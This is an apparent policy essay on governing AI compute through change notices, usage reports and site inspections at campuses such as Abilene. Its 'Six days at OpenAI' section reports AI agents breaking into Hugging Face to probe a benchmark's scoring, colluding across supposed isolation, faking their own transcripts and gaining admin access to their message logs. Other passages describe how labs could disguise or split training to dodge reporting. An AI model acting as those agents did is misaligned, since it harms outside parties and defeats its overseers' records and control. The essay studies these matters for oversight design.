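But averaging creates a way around the rule. A lab could switch an inference hall entirely to training for 18 days without passing 60 percent. With 100,000 H100s at a third of peak speed, it could do about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly two and a half times the usual estimate for GPT-4. Averaging over a week would catch that run but produce more notices about ordinary fluctuations. A change notice works well for tenants and owners, which change rarely, but counting the computing done is better for work that shifts by the hour.

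### Consent and early notice in nuclear regulation

Nuclear regulators have faced similar problems, because a reactor can change owners and a plant can change purpose. They handle the two cases differently.

Section 50.80 of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's regulations forbids transferring a reactor license without the commission's written consent. This includes indirect transfers, such as the sale of the company that owns the license holder. The applicant must explain the purpose of the transfer and provide much of the information about the new holder's identity, finances and technical ability that a first license would require. The commission approves the transfer if the new holder is qualified and the transfer is otherwise lawful.

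This lets the regulator refuse a change before it happens, but the process is slow. The energy company Entergy applied in December 2020 to transfer the license of its Palisades plant in Michigan to Holtec, a company that dismantles reactors, and the commission approved the transfer about a year later. At the June rate, a year's wait at Colossus 1 would have cost SpaceX up to $15 billion in lost rent, though it could have used some of the chips itself.

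The consent rule also depends on a license. A reactor's owner can't operate without one, so the commission can withhold consent to its transfer. No one needs a federal license to run an AI campus, so Congress would have to create one before a regulator could consent to its transfer.

Even with such a license, a rule copied from section 50.80 might have missed the May deal. Under that section, the commission reviews whether a new company is fit to run the reactor. SpaceX ran the machines at Colossus 1 before and after Anthropic arrived, so the license holder would not have changed. The rule would more likely have applied in February, when SpaceX bought xAI. For AI, the important question is often who uses the chips. Reactor licensing has no close equivalent, because operators don't rent reactors to customers who use them for different purposes.

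The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, relies on early notice. Under its standard safeguards agreement, a state gives the agency design information about its nuclear facilities, including each one's purpose, capacity and location. The state must also report relevant modifications early enough for the agency to adjust its checks. The IAEA uses this information to decide what to inspect and how, but it can't veto the changes.

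The IAEA's experience with reporting deadlines is a useful comparison. Its original rule let a state wait to report a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material first entered it. In 1992, after inspectors found that Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program, the agency's board asked states to report a plant as soon as they decided to build it. Iran accepted the stricter rule in 2003 but announced in 2007 that it was going back to the old one. In September 2009 it disclosed an enrichment plant near the city of Qom that had been under construction for at least two years. Iran argued that it had reported in time because no nuclear material had arrived. The IAEA replied that a state could not drop the newer rule on its own.

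A compute rule should count its reporting deadline from the day companies sign a deal, because a deadline tied to switching on the chips lets the builder go years without reporting. A 180-day deadline would not work in any case, since xAI got its first cluster at Colossus 1 running in 122 days and its first at Colossus 2 in 91.

The comparison is weaker for changes of use. Converting a nuclear plant usually takes construction work, which gives the state time to report and the inspectors something to see, whereas a lab can convert a hall overnight. The IAEA also gets its information from governments, while an American agency would get it from companies it can fine. That should make late filing easier to punish, but only if the agency can detect it.

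### Objections

Companies already announce some of these changes. Anthropic announced the Colossus 1 deal, and Crusoe announced Microsoft's arrival at Abilene. But while companies are proud of new capacity, they have little reason to publicize an exit right, a departing tenant or a clause that lets the landlord take the building back. Announcements can also be informal, as when the extension to Colossus 2 appeared as a post on X. Filing a notice would be little extra work for a company that has already announced a change, because it could copy most of the answers from its press release.

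The objection about speed is stronger. Musk wanted a short contract so that SpaceX could move capacity around. A lab with a sudden rush of users may need more chips within days, and a government that slowed it down would do harm for little reason. This is a good argument against requiring consent, but a much weaker one against requiring a notice that a provider can file in an afternoon while engineers set up the new tenant's access. Under the SpaceX agreements, either side already has to give the other 90 days' warning before it leaves, so sending the government a copy would delay nobody.

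The agency would still need to watch the number of filings. Anthropic and SpaceX signed and amended several agreements between May and October. If every amendment required a notice, the agency could receive dozens a year from each large provider, many of them about trivial changes such as a revised fee. The one-quarter threshold for changes in size is meant to prevent that, but may need to be higher.

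Companies will probably object most strongly on grounds of secrecy. SpaceX has already resisted publishing its contracts with Anthropic. Exit dates are sensitive because a cloud company that knows when Anthropic could lose its Memphis chips, and that replacements will arrive later, can charge more for capacity in between. Anthropic has now published those dates, but OpenAI and its suppliers have not.

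The obvious answer is to keep the filings confidential, as American law already does for large mergers. Companies must notify the antitrust agencies before such a merger, and the law exempts those filings from public-records requests. A compute agency could have the same exemption and publish only totals. Some risk would remain because a list of which lab uses which building, and for what, would be valuable to a foreign intelligence service. The agency should therefore collect as little as it needs, which is another reason to leave out the price.

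## Reporting how much computing is used, and for what

When the same chips train a model at night and serve users by day, an authority would learn more from a running count of computing use than from change notices. Compute reporting is a duty to supply such a count, and the laws and proposals on it involve three different reports.

- A cluster report covers hardware: that a large block of chips exists, where it is and how fast it could run.
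- A run report covers a model: that a developer has trained one, or is about to, with more than a set amount of compute.
- A usage report covers a customer: how much compute it used over a period.

At Abilene, Oracle would file the cluster and usage reports, and OpenAI would file the run report. The United States has tried cluster reports and run reports, but no known American law requires a usage report for a domestic campus.

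### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the finished model from theft, and how the model did in safety tests. Separately, companies had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster they owned or were developing that could exceed 10²⁰ operations a second and had links between machines faster than 100 gigabits a second, as Heim and colleagues describe.

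An H100 can do about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster threshold was equivalent to about 101,000 H100s. Abilene has roughly ten times that capacity. New Carlisle has eight times the threshold in total, but only about 45,000 H100-equivalents per building, so Amazon's duty would have depended on whether the buildings counted as one cluster. Lake Mariner's first building, with about 59,000, is below the threshold, but would exceed it if officials counted 8-bit operations, which an H100 does twice as fast. The order did not specify a number format.

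The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey companies about the country's industrial base. In September 2024 BIS proposed a rule to make the reporting regular. The rule would have applied to computing providers as well as AI developers, according to Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024). Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model or acquiring a cluster above the thresholds, or planned to within six months. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, notes that companies with nothing to report would have had to confirm that each quarter.

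Most of the information to be reported concerned the models. Skadden's *US AI Industry Reporting for Duty* (2024) lists as items to report who owned and held a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), how the company secured them, and the results of structured tests for flaws. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it needed the information to ensure that AI was reliable, could withstand cyberattacks and carried limited risk of misuse by foreign adversaries. An official would have learned that Oracle had a large cluster in Texas and that OpenAI had trained a large model, but not necessarily that OpenAI had trained it on Oracle's cluster.

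Some commenters wanted BIS to go further. In *Request for Comment on BIS Rule*, Chaudhry (2024) asked on behalf of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, for fuller quarterly reports, a confidential channel for workers, and a registry of chips to track large clusters. Cluster reports depend on the owner's honesty, but a record of who bought each chip would have let BIS notice a cluster that nobody had reported.

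The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that Executive Order 14148 rescinded the 2023 order on January 20, 2025. BIS never finalized the reporting rule. The Defense Production Act doesn't depend on either order, so a later president could try again to require reporting as long as Congress keeps renewing the Act. But Heim and colleagues consider the Act a weak basis for such a requirement. It lets the government demand information for a survey but doesn't set up an ongoing channel or a way to check the answers.

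Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the 2023 order at least showed that officials can administer reporting based on compute, and that reporting by cloud providers is feasible. That seems generous, since BIS ran a pilot survey in 2024 but the quarterly system never started. The episode is decent evidence that a few large companies can answer a questionnaire, but it provides no evidence about whether their answers would stay accurate after several years, or once an answer could get them into trouble.

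The federal approach since then doesn't count compute. President Trump's June 2026 order on AI and security calls for a classified benchmarking process that companies may use to measure a model's cyber capabilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes the order as expanding voluntary oversight without requiring licenses. Officials may therefore learn what a model can do without learning which campus produced it or how much compute it took.

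### Laws in Europe, California and New York

Three laws now impose duties based on training compute. The EU's AI Act defines a "provider" as the company that develops a model and puts it on the market, so OpenAI is a provider but Oracle, as OpenAI's cloud company, is not. The table uses "developer" instead to avoid confusion.

| Law | Threshold | Developer's main duties | Does the developer report its compute? | Duty on the compute provider |
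|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will; test the model and reduce serious risks | Yes, in technical documents that the Commission's AI Office can request | None |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Publish safety information about new models; report serious incidents to the state | No | None |
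| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | 10²⁶ operations | Similar to California's, with a 72-hour deadline for incidents; the largest developers register with a state office | No | None |

In California and New York, the threshold only determines who has to comply. A developer that files as covered reveals that it has passed 10²⁶ operations at least once, but it doesn't have to state whether its latest model took 2 × 10²⁶ or 50 × 10²⁶, or where it was trained. False statements can lead to fines, but these are small for a large lab. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million (Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*).

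An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required companies that operate large computing clusters to identify any customer renting enough compute to train a covered model, ask about the customer's business purpose and assess whether it intended to train such a model. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, and SB 53 left those duties out.

Heim and colleagues note that a separate EU energy rule requires owners and operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their installed power, energy use, and incoming and outgoing data traffic. Those figures would give an official a rough idea of a site's size and whether it mostly serves outside users. But the rule's purpose is energy efficiency, and it doesn't cover sites in Texas or Indiana.

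Ansari observes that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on developers' self-reported compute figures, and that none has an independent technical way to check them. Compute providers could check them most easily, but none of the three laws gives providers a role.

### Counting operations

To estimate how much compute a customer used, a provider multiplies four numbers:

compute = chips × peak speed × utilization × time.

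Peak speed is the most operations a chip can do each second. Utilization is the share of that speed the chip reaches, which is well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

Take 100,000 H100s running at 35 percent utilization:

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.35 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second.

At that rate the chips reach 10²⁶ operations in about 33 days. If they spent those 33 days answering users' questions instead, the provider would have the same tenant and contract, and possibly the same invoice. Checking the tenant's name would give the same result in both cases, though only training might bring the lab under California's law.

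This cluster would also have fallen outside the 2023 order's cluster reporting requirement, because its peak speed at 16 bits is 9.9 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, 1 percent under the threshold. The table shows the same calculation for the three campuses, using Epoch AI's estimates of their size.

| Site | H100-equivalents | Peak speed at 16 bits, operations a second | Time to 10²⁵ (EU) | Time to 10²⁶ (California, New York) |
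|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene | about 1,000,000 | 9.9 × 10²⁰ | 8 hours | 3.3 days |
| New Carlisle | about 818,000 | 8.1 × 10²⁰ | 10 hours | 4.1 days |
| Example cluster | 100,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 3.3 days | 33 days |
| Lake Mariner, first building | about 59,000 | 5.8 × 10¹⁹ | 5.7 days | 57 days |

The provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records, and the manufacturer publishes the peak speed, but utilization is uncertain. The example cluster would need 47 days to reach 10²⁶ at 25 percent utilization and 26 days at 45 percent. Published estimates are also somewhat imprecise. Heim and colleagues illustrate the 10²⁶ threshold with about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34 percent utilization, but the formula gives 1.6 × 10²⁶ for those figures. The European Commission's guidelines accept estimates that a developer believes are within 30 percent, which is probably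 about as much precision as a regulator needs.

Heim and colleagues distinguish two ways to count how much computing a customer uses. A theoretical count is based on the hardware assigned to the customer and an assumed utilization. An empirical count is based on measurements, such as chip counters, traffic between machines, or power draw. The theoretical count is easy to do and hard to falsify, but it can't distinguish a busy cluster from an idle one.

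Either method gives an upper limit on the size of any single training run. This limit is useful when providers rent to strangers, since a customer that used 10²⁴ operations all year cannot have trained a model with 10²⁶. At a frontier campus it excludes almost nothing, because the 100,000 H100s could complete eleven runs of 10²⁶ operations in a year, and Abilene more than a hundred. OpenAI could also have used the same total for one very large run, or for no training at all. A usage report for such a site therefore has to break down the total by type of work to be useful.

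### Telling training from inference

Chips that stay steadily busy with little outside traffic suggest training, while constant outside traffic suggests inference. Chips in a large training run also exchange data with each other at regular intervals. Six commercial providers told Heim and colleagues that they often already collect this kind of data to make their services run better.

The crudest test for large-scale training is based only on the hardware a customer orders. Someone who wants tens of thousands of tightly linked chips probably intends to train a large model. This works well for picking one customer out of thousands, but the tenant at Abilene always meets the test, so a provider there has to look at chip activity over time to tell what the computing is used for.

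The 95 percent accuracy that Heim and colleagues cite for such tests comes from classifiers that learned from MIT's records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips. They distinguished jobs built on ten different model designs, not training from inference, so the figure doesn't measure how often a provider would mistake a training hall for an inference hall. The result does show that jobs leave distinctive traces, and it is encouraging that other researchers got similar accuracy on scientific computing jobs from power draw alone.

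Heim and colleagues doubt that the classifiers' accuracy would carry over to commercial sites, partly because the researchers who measured it ran most of the jobs themselves and used only a few kinds of hardware at a limited range of sizes. Ansari adds that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against customers who try to disguise their work.

A single tenant makes the problem easier in one respect, because the provider can watch the same hall for a long time. Watching longer reduces random errors, but it doesn't help with unfamiliar work, which is what a frontier lab does most. If a classifier is wrong about a hall 5 percent of the time on any given day, and its errors are independent from day to day, a majority vote over a week will be wrong only about 0.02 percent of the time. The errors probably wouldn't be independent, though. If the classifier mistakes a lab's new training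 method for inference on Monday, it will do the same on Tuesday, and the weekly vote will be wrong as well.

Reinforcement learning is a good example of unfamiliar work. In this stage of training, a model attempts huge numbers of tasks and the lab adjusts it according to the results. Most of the computing goes into running the model, so on the chips it looks a lot like inference, but California's law counts it toward the training threshold. For the provider, outside traffic is probably a better clue than chip activity, because a data hall doing this work would have hardly any, unlike one serving users.

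Heim and colleagues suggest combining the methods. A provider would list its configurations capable of frontier training, collect example data on each one, and set technical thresholds that distinguish the types of work. It would then ask customers to declare what they are running, check the declarations automatically, and follow up where the result is unclear. At Abilene, Oracle would ask OpenAI which halls are training and compare the answer with the data. Oracle would need new example data whenever the hardware or OpenAI's methods changed.

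A lab could also disguise its work. This generally wastes computing, and Heim and colleagues suggest that the waste might be too expensive on a run that costs tens of millions of dollars. That depends on what the lab would lose by being honest. Almost no lab would give up a tenth of its chips just to avoid filling out a form, but some might do so to avoid a months-long delay while a rival releases its model.

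### Comparing the lab's figures with the provider's

A lab knows far more about its own work than any provider does, so a provider's report is mainly useful as a second source. The comparison works like bookkeeping. Over a 90-day quarter, the 100,000-chip cluster has 216 million chip-hours available. Suppose the lab's report accounts for them like this:

| Use | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One training run of 10²⁶ operations | 80 million |
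| Serving users | 110 million |
| Experiments | 20 million |
| Idle or under repair | 6 million |
| Total | 216 million |

The provider can confirm the total from its own records. It can't confirm the individual lines as easily, but they have to add up to the total. To leave out the training run, the lab would have to move its 80 million chip-hours to another line, perhaps by claiming 190 million hours of serving users. The provider could then see that outside traffic was much too low for that figure. Without a provider's report, the lab could leave the hours out.

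If the two totals agree only to within 5 percent, about 11 million chip-hours could be unaccounted for, enough for roughly 1.3 × 10²⁵ operations at 35 percent utilization. That is above the European threshold and well below the American ones. On a cluster of this size, the comparison could therefore work fairly well for enforcing a rule set at 10²⁶ operations, but it would be too coarse for one set at 10²⁵. On a campus the size of Abilene, 5 percent would be ten times as much computing.

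The two sources also have to be independent. Heim and colleagues warn that a provider with close financial ties to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to collude in false reporting, and Amazon and Google each own a large stake in Anthropic. Billing records would be the hardest to falsify through collusion, because investors also rely on them.

If a lab runs its own machines, as Anthropic may in Kentucky, the landlord's only comparable record is the electricity meter. Epoch AI's figures imply about 820 watts per H100-equivalent at Abilene and 1,270 at New Carlisle, so a building drawing 100 megawatts might contain from 79,000 to 121,000 H100-equivalents, depending on the chips. The meter would show roughly how much hardware was on, which is enough to catch a very large omission. It would be weaker evidence of what the hardware was doing, and Ansari found no published study of how often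 power readings alone would wrongly indicate training.

### Adding up several providers

In May 2026 The Decoder listed five compute deals for Anthropic: with SpaceX, Amazon, Google and Broadcom, Microsoft and Nvidia, and Fluidstack. The S-1 later named Nscale and Lambda as well. Each provider can count only the compute it supplies, so none can calculate Anthropic's total.

The total matters because California's law counts all the compute that goes into a model, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Suppose a lab uses 7 × 10²⁵ operations for the main training run at one provider's campus and 5 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning at another's. The model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is over the threshold, but neither provider has seen a job that exceeds it. A lab might divide the work this way because each site's chips suit a different stage, not to hide anything.

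Adding up the providers' reports can also overstate the total. When CoreWeave supplies capacity that Google sells on to OpenAI, CoreWeave would report Google's usage and Google would report OpenAI's. If both reports covered the same 10²⁶ operations, an official who added them would get 2 × 10²⁶. Each entry therefore needs to identify the site and the block of chips, and to note whether the customer is reselling the capacity.

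The lab could add up its own usage, since it knows what it uses everywhere. But then the total would depend on the lab again, and the provider's reports could only be used to check parts of it. Providers could instead share data with one another. Heim and colleagues suggest a technical system that would do this without exposing customers' secrets, but acknowledge that it could raise antitrust problems. These problems would be worse for Anthropic than for most customers, because Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell AI models and would be exchanging details of a competitor's operations. It would be simpler for each provider to report separately to a government agency, so that only the agency and the lab would see the total.

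### A proposal for twice-yearly audits

The most concrete recent plan for usage reports comes from export control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes "compute provisioning audits" of foreign cloud companies that buy American chips. Under the proposal, BIS could let a company buy the chips only if it supplies no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers, and the audits would check that it keeps to the limit.

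The provider would collect its allocation logs and billing records for each customer, along with measurements such as utilization or power draw where it has them. It would then apply the four-part formula to each customer, using a default utilization where it has no measurement. It would add up each customer's jobs and check the sum against the chip-hours it billed. Twice a year it would send BIS, or a BIS-accredited auditor, a list of each customer's total operations with the supporting records.

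Avellar and Grunewald rate the audits as moderately effective and relatively invasive, and suggest limiting them to large customers in high-risk countries. They think cloud companies would probably need a platform for sharing information, similar to the one American banks use against fraud, because a customer could divide its work among several providers. They also suggest using private auditors because BIS is short of money and staff, though no system for accrediting them exists yet.

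If Oracle filed the same report for Abilene, it would list only OpenAI. At 35 percent utilization, OpenAI's half-year total would be about 5.5 × 10²⁷ operations, or 55 times the American threshold for a training run. For a foreign cloud company with a hundred customers, a list of totals could reveal that a barred customer was using far more computing than expected. At Abilene, an official could have estimated the total from satellite images. The report would start to add information if it divided the total between training, serving users and other work, which the proposal doesn't require.

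Twice a year would also be too slow for run reports. If a lab started training on the example cluster on January 2, it would pass 10²⁶ operations in early February, but the authority would first see the total in July at the earliest, when the lab could already have released the model. Europe's two-week deadline is much better, and the change notice would give earlier warning than either. The delay matters less for usage reports if the authority uses them to check what labs have already told it. Quarterly usage reports would fit in with the accounts that Oracle and SpaceX already prepare for investors, and would be more informative about use than the monthly reports under BIS's November rule, which track chip deliveries.

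### Training across many sites

Cluster and run reports are both based on the assumption that frontier training takes place in large, visible groups of chips. Rahman's simulations suggest that a determined developer could pass every current threshold with hardware spread over many sites, each too small to report. If he is right, a government relying on these reports could miss a developer it had never heard of.

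Scattering a training run to avoid detection is a much smaller problem with OpenAI or Anthropic. They already have campuses that can pass 10²⁶ operations in days, and doing so would make the run less efficient. They would also have to explain why their known chips were idle, or find many more. The more relevant case for them is linking sites as an ordinary business practice, as Project Rainier does across three states. Amazon owns the chips at all of those sites, and Heim and colleagues consider it relatively straightforward for a single provider to detect a run spread over its own sites.

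They also address runs split among providers. If the threshold sits slightly above today's largest models, and each new generation takes about ten times as much compute, a developer would need more than ten providers to keep each share below the threshold. This argument is reasonable for a secretive newcomer. But a lab with a whole campus at each of several providers exceeds the threshold at every one, whatever it is doing. Splitting a run wouldn't hide that the lab is a very large customer, but it could hide how large a particular model is, and only a total for the whole lab would correct that.

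### Capability that doesn't come from training

Another objection is that training compute is becoming a worse guide to what an AI system can do. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to get more out of a model without a large training run. A user can let it think for longer, build it into a system with tools and other models, or give it access to something its developer didn't have, such as classified data. In one of the paper's examples, DeepSeek's V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes).

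This weakens the case for relying only on reports of training runs. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and then run with a lot of computing might be more dangerous than one trained with 2 × 10²⁶ and run with little, but only the second would cross the American thresholds. A lower threshold would help for a while but would also cover many harmless models.

The same evidence strengthens the case for including inference in usage reports. If running a model for longer makes it more capable, officials should want to know how much compute a lab uses to run its models. Heim and colleagues point out that inference compute also indicates how many copies of a model are running and how fast. A lab that moved half of Abilene's compute from serving customers to running its own models on research problems would not file a run report. A usage report that separated the lab's own use of its models from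 its customers' use would show the change, though only the lab could provide that breakdown with any confidence.

Usage reports would not catch small users, and counting compute at frontier campuses would cover only the labs with the most to spend. Once someone has worked out how to build a better system around an existing model, others can copy it cheaply, and they may need too little compute for any provider to notice. Goemans and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, want governments to add rules about systems, companies and cloud services to those about models, though they expect some of the new rules to face serious legal and technical obstacles.

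### Privacy and trade secrets

Providers can produce usage reports without reading anyone's code or data, which removes the worst privacy problem. The remaining problem is that the reports could reveal commercial secrets. Anthropic published its compute spending to sell shares, but not a breakdown by site or chip type. A rival that knew when 100,000 chips switched from serving users to training could guess when the next model was due. Heim and colleagues also note that detailed measurements from individual machines could reveal something about the customer's data. The simplest protection is to report monthly totals for each data hall and leave the detailed measurements with the provider.

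Agencies often protect companies by publishing statistics without names, and Heim and colleagues suggest anonymized figures for tracking national trends. Removing the name doesn't hide the tenant of a single-tenant campus. If an agency published that a site in Abilene had used 2 × 10²⁷ operations for training, readers would know that OpenAI had used them. Even a total for Texas might reveal OpenAI's use. An agency would have to keep the site reports confidential and publish only national figures, covering enough labs that no company could subtract its own use and work out a rival's.

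Providers could instead report only when they have reasonable grounds to suspect a violation, which Heim and colleagues suggest as a way to send less information to the government. This would suit a provider with thousands of customers, but if the provider has only one, it would leave the most important judgment to a company that depends on that tenant's rent. The government would also have no regular figures to compare with the lab's. Reporting totals routinely reveals more, but the provider doesn't have to accuse its customer.

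Technology may eventually reduce the conflict. Many recent chips, including the H100, have a protected area that can run code without the machine's owner seeing it. In principle, a lab could use this area to prove to a regulator how much compute a training run took, without revealing the model or the data. Heim and colleagues wrote in 2024 that developers had not fully tested these methods in commercial use, and that proofs about training were less advanced than proofs about finished models. Until the methods are ready, an official who doubts both the lab's and the provider's figures has to send someone to look at the records.

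## Inspection of the site, the records and the lab

An inspector checking Oracle's and OpenAI's figures for Abilene could count the chips at the campus and see how they are connected. Oracle's records would show how many hours the chips ran and how much power they drew. To learn what the chips were doing, and why, the inspector would need access to OpenAI's logs, models and staff.

### What an inspector could learn in each place

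Inspectors could count the chips at Abilene in about 50 working hours if the site held only GB200 racks, assuming roughly 6,000 racks at half a minute each. The count would test Epoch AI's outside estimate and reveal any hall that a report had left out. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think governments could begin such visits immediately, and suggest that inspectors also set up cameras to make sure that chips don't leave.

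An inspector can also learn something from the wiring. Chips that train a large model together need very fast links, so a hall without them is poorly suited to a big training run. But a hall with fast links can be used for training or other work, and a frontier campus has many such halls. A visit also wouldn't show who is using a given rack. Five GB200 racks are enough to cross the threshold in BIS's November rule, and five racks that OpenAI had sublet would look like all the others.

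Oracle's records cover the days between visits. If Oracle already had to report its totals, the inspector would compare them with the logs, invoices and meter readings behind them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a similar sequence for the largest data centers, with regular usage reports first and inspections added later. The inspectors' findings should match the reports. Inspectors would also check that nobody had tampered with the chips. These checks would catch a provider that understated its tenant's hours, but the inspector would know little more than the provider about what the hours were for.

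The lab keeps the fullest record of each job, including the model, the code and the person who started it. An inspector there could find out whether a data hall that appeared to be serving users was running reinforcement learning instead. But the lab chooses and prepares much of what a visitor sees, and the volume of material can be overwhelming, as three researchers found at OpenAI in the summer of 2026.

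### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI took a week or more to work out that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. The developer's identity was clear once OpenAI came forward.

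A customer check could have identified the wrong party, because the agents ran part of the attack from a computing environment set up by a customer of another cloud company, Modal. Modal could have fully verified that customer and still not known who was using its machines.

Hugging Face's forensic analysis found about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Early accounts, including The Decoder's, said the goal was to steal test solutions. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organization, then examined OpenAI's records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the automated scoring worked. They also found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant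 to isolate from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

The day before the review began, METR published a list of the access investigators need after a serious incident. The table compares that list, as The Decoder reported it, with the access the three researchers got.

| Access METR wants | What the researchers had at OpenAI |
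|---|---|
| Ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the internal research model behind about 95 percent of the agents |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, with a little over 90 percent of the activity on the agents' main message board |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None; the agreed scope left out how the behavior arose in training |

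OpenAI told the visiting researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the main model, and that its own researchers could not use it either. The visitors could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for datasets. OpenAI also limited the review to June 26 through July 13, which excluded a later break-in by agents into its own infrastructure. The review did not cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards or its response.

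OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published report. It allowed 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the private version had more than 100. Wijk and colleagues write that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they say otherwise.

The researchers initially planned to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. They pointed out the gaps, and OpenAI invited them back twice, the last time with 1,196 transcripts. They revised and expanded their report substantially each time. If OpenAI had stopped after the first visit, the researchers would have had no right to further access.

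The records had problems that nobody at OpenAI intended. Some agents had learned to fake entries in their own transcripts, and the researchers found small tests of the technique in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts. By July 19, the day before OpenAI copied the messages, agents also had administrator access to a system that held them. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any way that matters, but can't rule it out. This is a good reason to keep a second set of records at the provider, although these agents had just broken into one outside company and might have been able to break into the provider too.

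The evidence for the main findings is still fairly strong. The researchers traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the agents that wrote them, which is how they know their transcripts were nearly complete. The interpretation is weaker. Many transcripts ran to millions of words or more, so the researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read them. They noticed errors and could not rule out that it had misled them.

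None of these findings depended on knowing which data center ran the agents, and a visitor to the building that week would have seen only that the chips were in use.

### Powers and promises in December 2026

Outsiders have several routes into a frontier lab, and the table lists the main ones.

| Power or promise | Attaches to | Force | Known use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers over general-purpose models, since August 2026 | The lab | Law, with fines | None known |
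| Outside auditors under the White House accord of September 2026 | The lab | Voluntary | No published audit known |
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | The lab | Agreement with each evaluator | METR has had access since October |
| OpenAI's embedded evaluators | The lab | Promise | None known; the Hugging Face review was a separate agreement |
| Illinois audits | The lab | Law | None; they start in 2028 |

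All five apply to the lab. Fire and workplace-safety inspectors can visit Abilene, but no American official is known to have a specific power to enter the site and find out what the chips are being used for.

The European power is the strongest on paper. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from a model's developer and, if those are insufficient, evaluate the model itself. It can request access through an API or to the source code, and can appoint outside experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The rules cover OpenAI and Anthropic because they offer their models in Europe, wherever they train them. But the articles on general-purpose models don't let officials enter a data center, and the Act's list of required documents covers training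 compute and energy use but doesn't expressly include where the training took place.

The White House accord is much looser. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes it as a commitment to independent external auditors, and stresses that the companies still have considerable control over what outsiders see. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI as signers, but not Oracle or Amazon. An auditor could ask OpenAI for its Abilene logs, but the accord does not entitle the auditor to Oracle's.

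Anthropic has gone furthest in practice. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that in mid-October the company gave six METR employees laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams have. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question.

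SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of evaluators, so it needs permission to publish.

It is unclear whether METR's access covers what runs at New Carlisle. Anthropic's risk teams can presumably see which large training runs are under way, so METR may be able to as well. But METR's job is to assess Anthropic's risks and practices, and nobody has asked it to check Anthropic's computing against Amazon's records.

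The Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has also opened an industry-wide probe of AI labs, as Tom's Guide notes. The agency is more forceful than an embedded evaluator because it can demand documents that a lab doesn't want to hand over, though the lab can contest the demand in court. But it investigates possible violations of the law and doesn't routinely check what labs train.

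### What a landlord can agree to

If Oracle invited federal inspectors to Abilene, it could probably show them the halls, the cabling and its own billing records, subject to whatever it has promised OpenAI. It could not show them OpenAI's models or code, because a cloud customer can encrypt its data and hold the keys itself.

Oracle's permission would also carry little legal weight. In *Chapman v. United States* (1961), the Supreme Court held that a landlord could not consent to a police search of a house he had rented out. That was a criminal case about a home, but the principle applies reasonably well to a tenant's servers. TeraWulf, the landlord at the Kentucky campus that Anthropic leases directly, could offer an inspector even less. It could show the substation, but Anthropic has leased the halls for 20 years.

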